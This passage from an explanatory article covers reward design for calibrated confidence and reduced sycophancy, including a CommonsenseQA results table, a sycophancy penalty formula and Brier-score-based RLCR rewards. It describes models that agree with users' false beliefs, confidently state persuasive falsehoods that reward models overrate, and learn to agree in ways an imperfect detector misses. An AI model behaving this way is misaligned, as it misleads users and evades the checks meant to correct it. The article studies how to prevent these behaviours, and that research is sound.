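where r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, r̄ is the running average, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 if it states 90% confidence but only 1.2 if it states 20%. For an answer that scores 0.5, the order reverses, with 0.1 for stating 90% and 0.8 for stating 20%.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when the model answered without first writing out its reasoning.

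| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 76.4% | 0.58 |
| Retrained reward model | 0.121 | 77.1% | 0.56 |
| Reward adjusted by running average | 0.046 | 77.0% | 0.58 |

Both corrections reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy, so the model's confidence was closer to its average accuracy. But AUC did not improve, so its confidence was no better at showing which answers were wrong. On two tests of general ability, the corrected versions of this model scored between slightly above and slightly below the ordinary one. On school mathematics problems answered without written working, all versions answered only about one in ten correctly, and calibration error stayed at 0.80 or higher.

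Neither method checks whether an answer is true. The first treats the losing answer as one that deserves low confidence, although both answers may be correct and the loser just less thorough. The second treats an above-average score as a sign of correctness. If a reward model overrates a persuasive falsehood, the adjustment adds a bonus for stating it confidently. A correct but plain answer that scores below average loses reward for expressing justified confidence.

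### A penalty for agreeing

The mathematics of the reward gap also gives a way to stop training from increasing sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from answers that agree with a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, and the penalty applies only to prompts where the user is wrong. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

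λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀))

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the original policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If corrections already have the higher average, training won't increase agreement and the penalty is zero. Otherwise, the penalty keeps agreement at its original level. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that meet this limit, the result is the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

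In the earlier example, 30% of a policy's answers were wrong, all of them scored 0.16 higher than the rest, and training at β = 5 raised their share to 49%. If those wrong answers are the ones that agree with the user, the formula gives a penalty of 0.16. Subtracting it from their scores removes their advantage, so their share stays at 30% after training.

That leaves all the sycophancy the model had before this stage. The models Yang and colleagues tested already had nearly all their sycophancy by then, so this penalty would have made little difference. A developer could set a larger penalty to push agreement below its original level, but would no longer be guaranteed to change the policy as little as possible.

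Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computing, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that holds agreement steady on average. The penalty also requires reliably detecting both agreement and false beliefs, which is harder because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support one by leaving things out. A policy that trains against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

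Mistakes in the other direction penalise correct agreement. Suppose the user is right, 70% of the policy's initial answers correctly agree, and the reward model scores all answers equally. Applying the penalty of 0.16 by mistake at β = 5 would reduce correct agreement to 51%. The policy would then more often wrongly tell the user with chicken thawed in the fridge that it isn't safe to refreeze.

Earlier researchers found that penalising agreement reduces sycophancy when a reward model picks the best of several answers. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested their formula in training, or measured whether it preserves more of the benefits of preference training than cruder penalties do.

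### Rewarding answers that someone can check

Where a reference answer exists, a developer can reward correctness instead of approval. The simplest such reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training on true correctness made Wen and colleagues' models more accurate, but *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this reward still encourages a model to guess when it is unsure. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) adds that it ignores confidence, so a confident error gets the same score as a hesitant one.

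Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) adds a penalty based on the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. In the notation of *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the reward is

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
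|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Under RLCR, a model that is right 70% of the time earns an average of 0.49 if it always states 70% confidence, but only 0.40 if it always claims certainty. In the earlier version of this example, preference labels favoured the overconfident model even with an ideal rater. RLCR keeps the size of each loss, so the better-calibrated model scores higher.

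A model that states its true chance of being correct, q, still scores q² on average, so greater accuracy raises its score. But *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) notes that a correct answer with zero confidence scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence. The paper tests two alternatives. One gives the calibration term a third of its usual weight, which raises the minimum score for a correct answer to 0.67. The other guarantees at least 1 for a correct answer and at most 0 for a wrong one.

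Training can also reward only the confidence levels that a model outputs. If the model gives "95%" almost every time, training has few examples of justified doubt to reinforce.

The main difficulty is obtaining the reference answers, which don't exist for many tasks. A proof checker or an answer key can verify a solution to a mathematics problem, and a test can show that code fails, but these tools can't be used to judge whether a condolence letter is kind or which of two good stories is better. A message to a sister after a quarrel has no correct version, and simulating its outcome would require predicting her reaction well.

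RLCR in this form is difficult to apply to long answers, even factual ones, because it requires a single answer that is either right or wrong. An answer with ten claims may be right about eight, and the two errors may be trivial or dangerous. A developer could reward each claim separately, but would then need a verdict on every claim and a way to credit the answer for including useful content.
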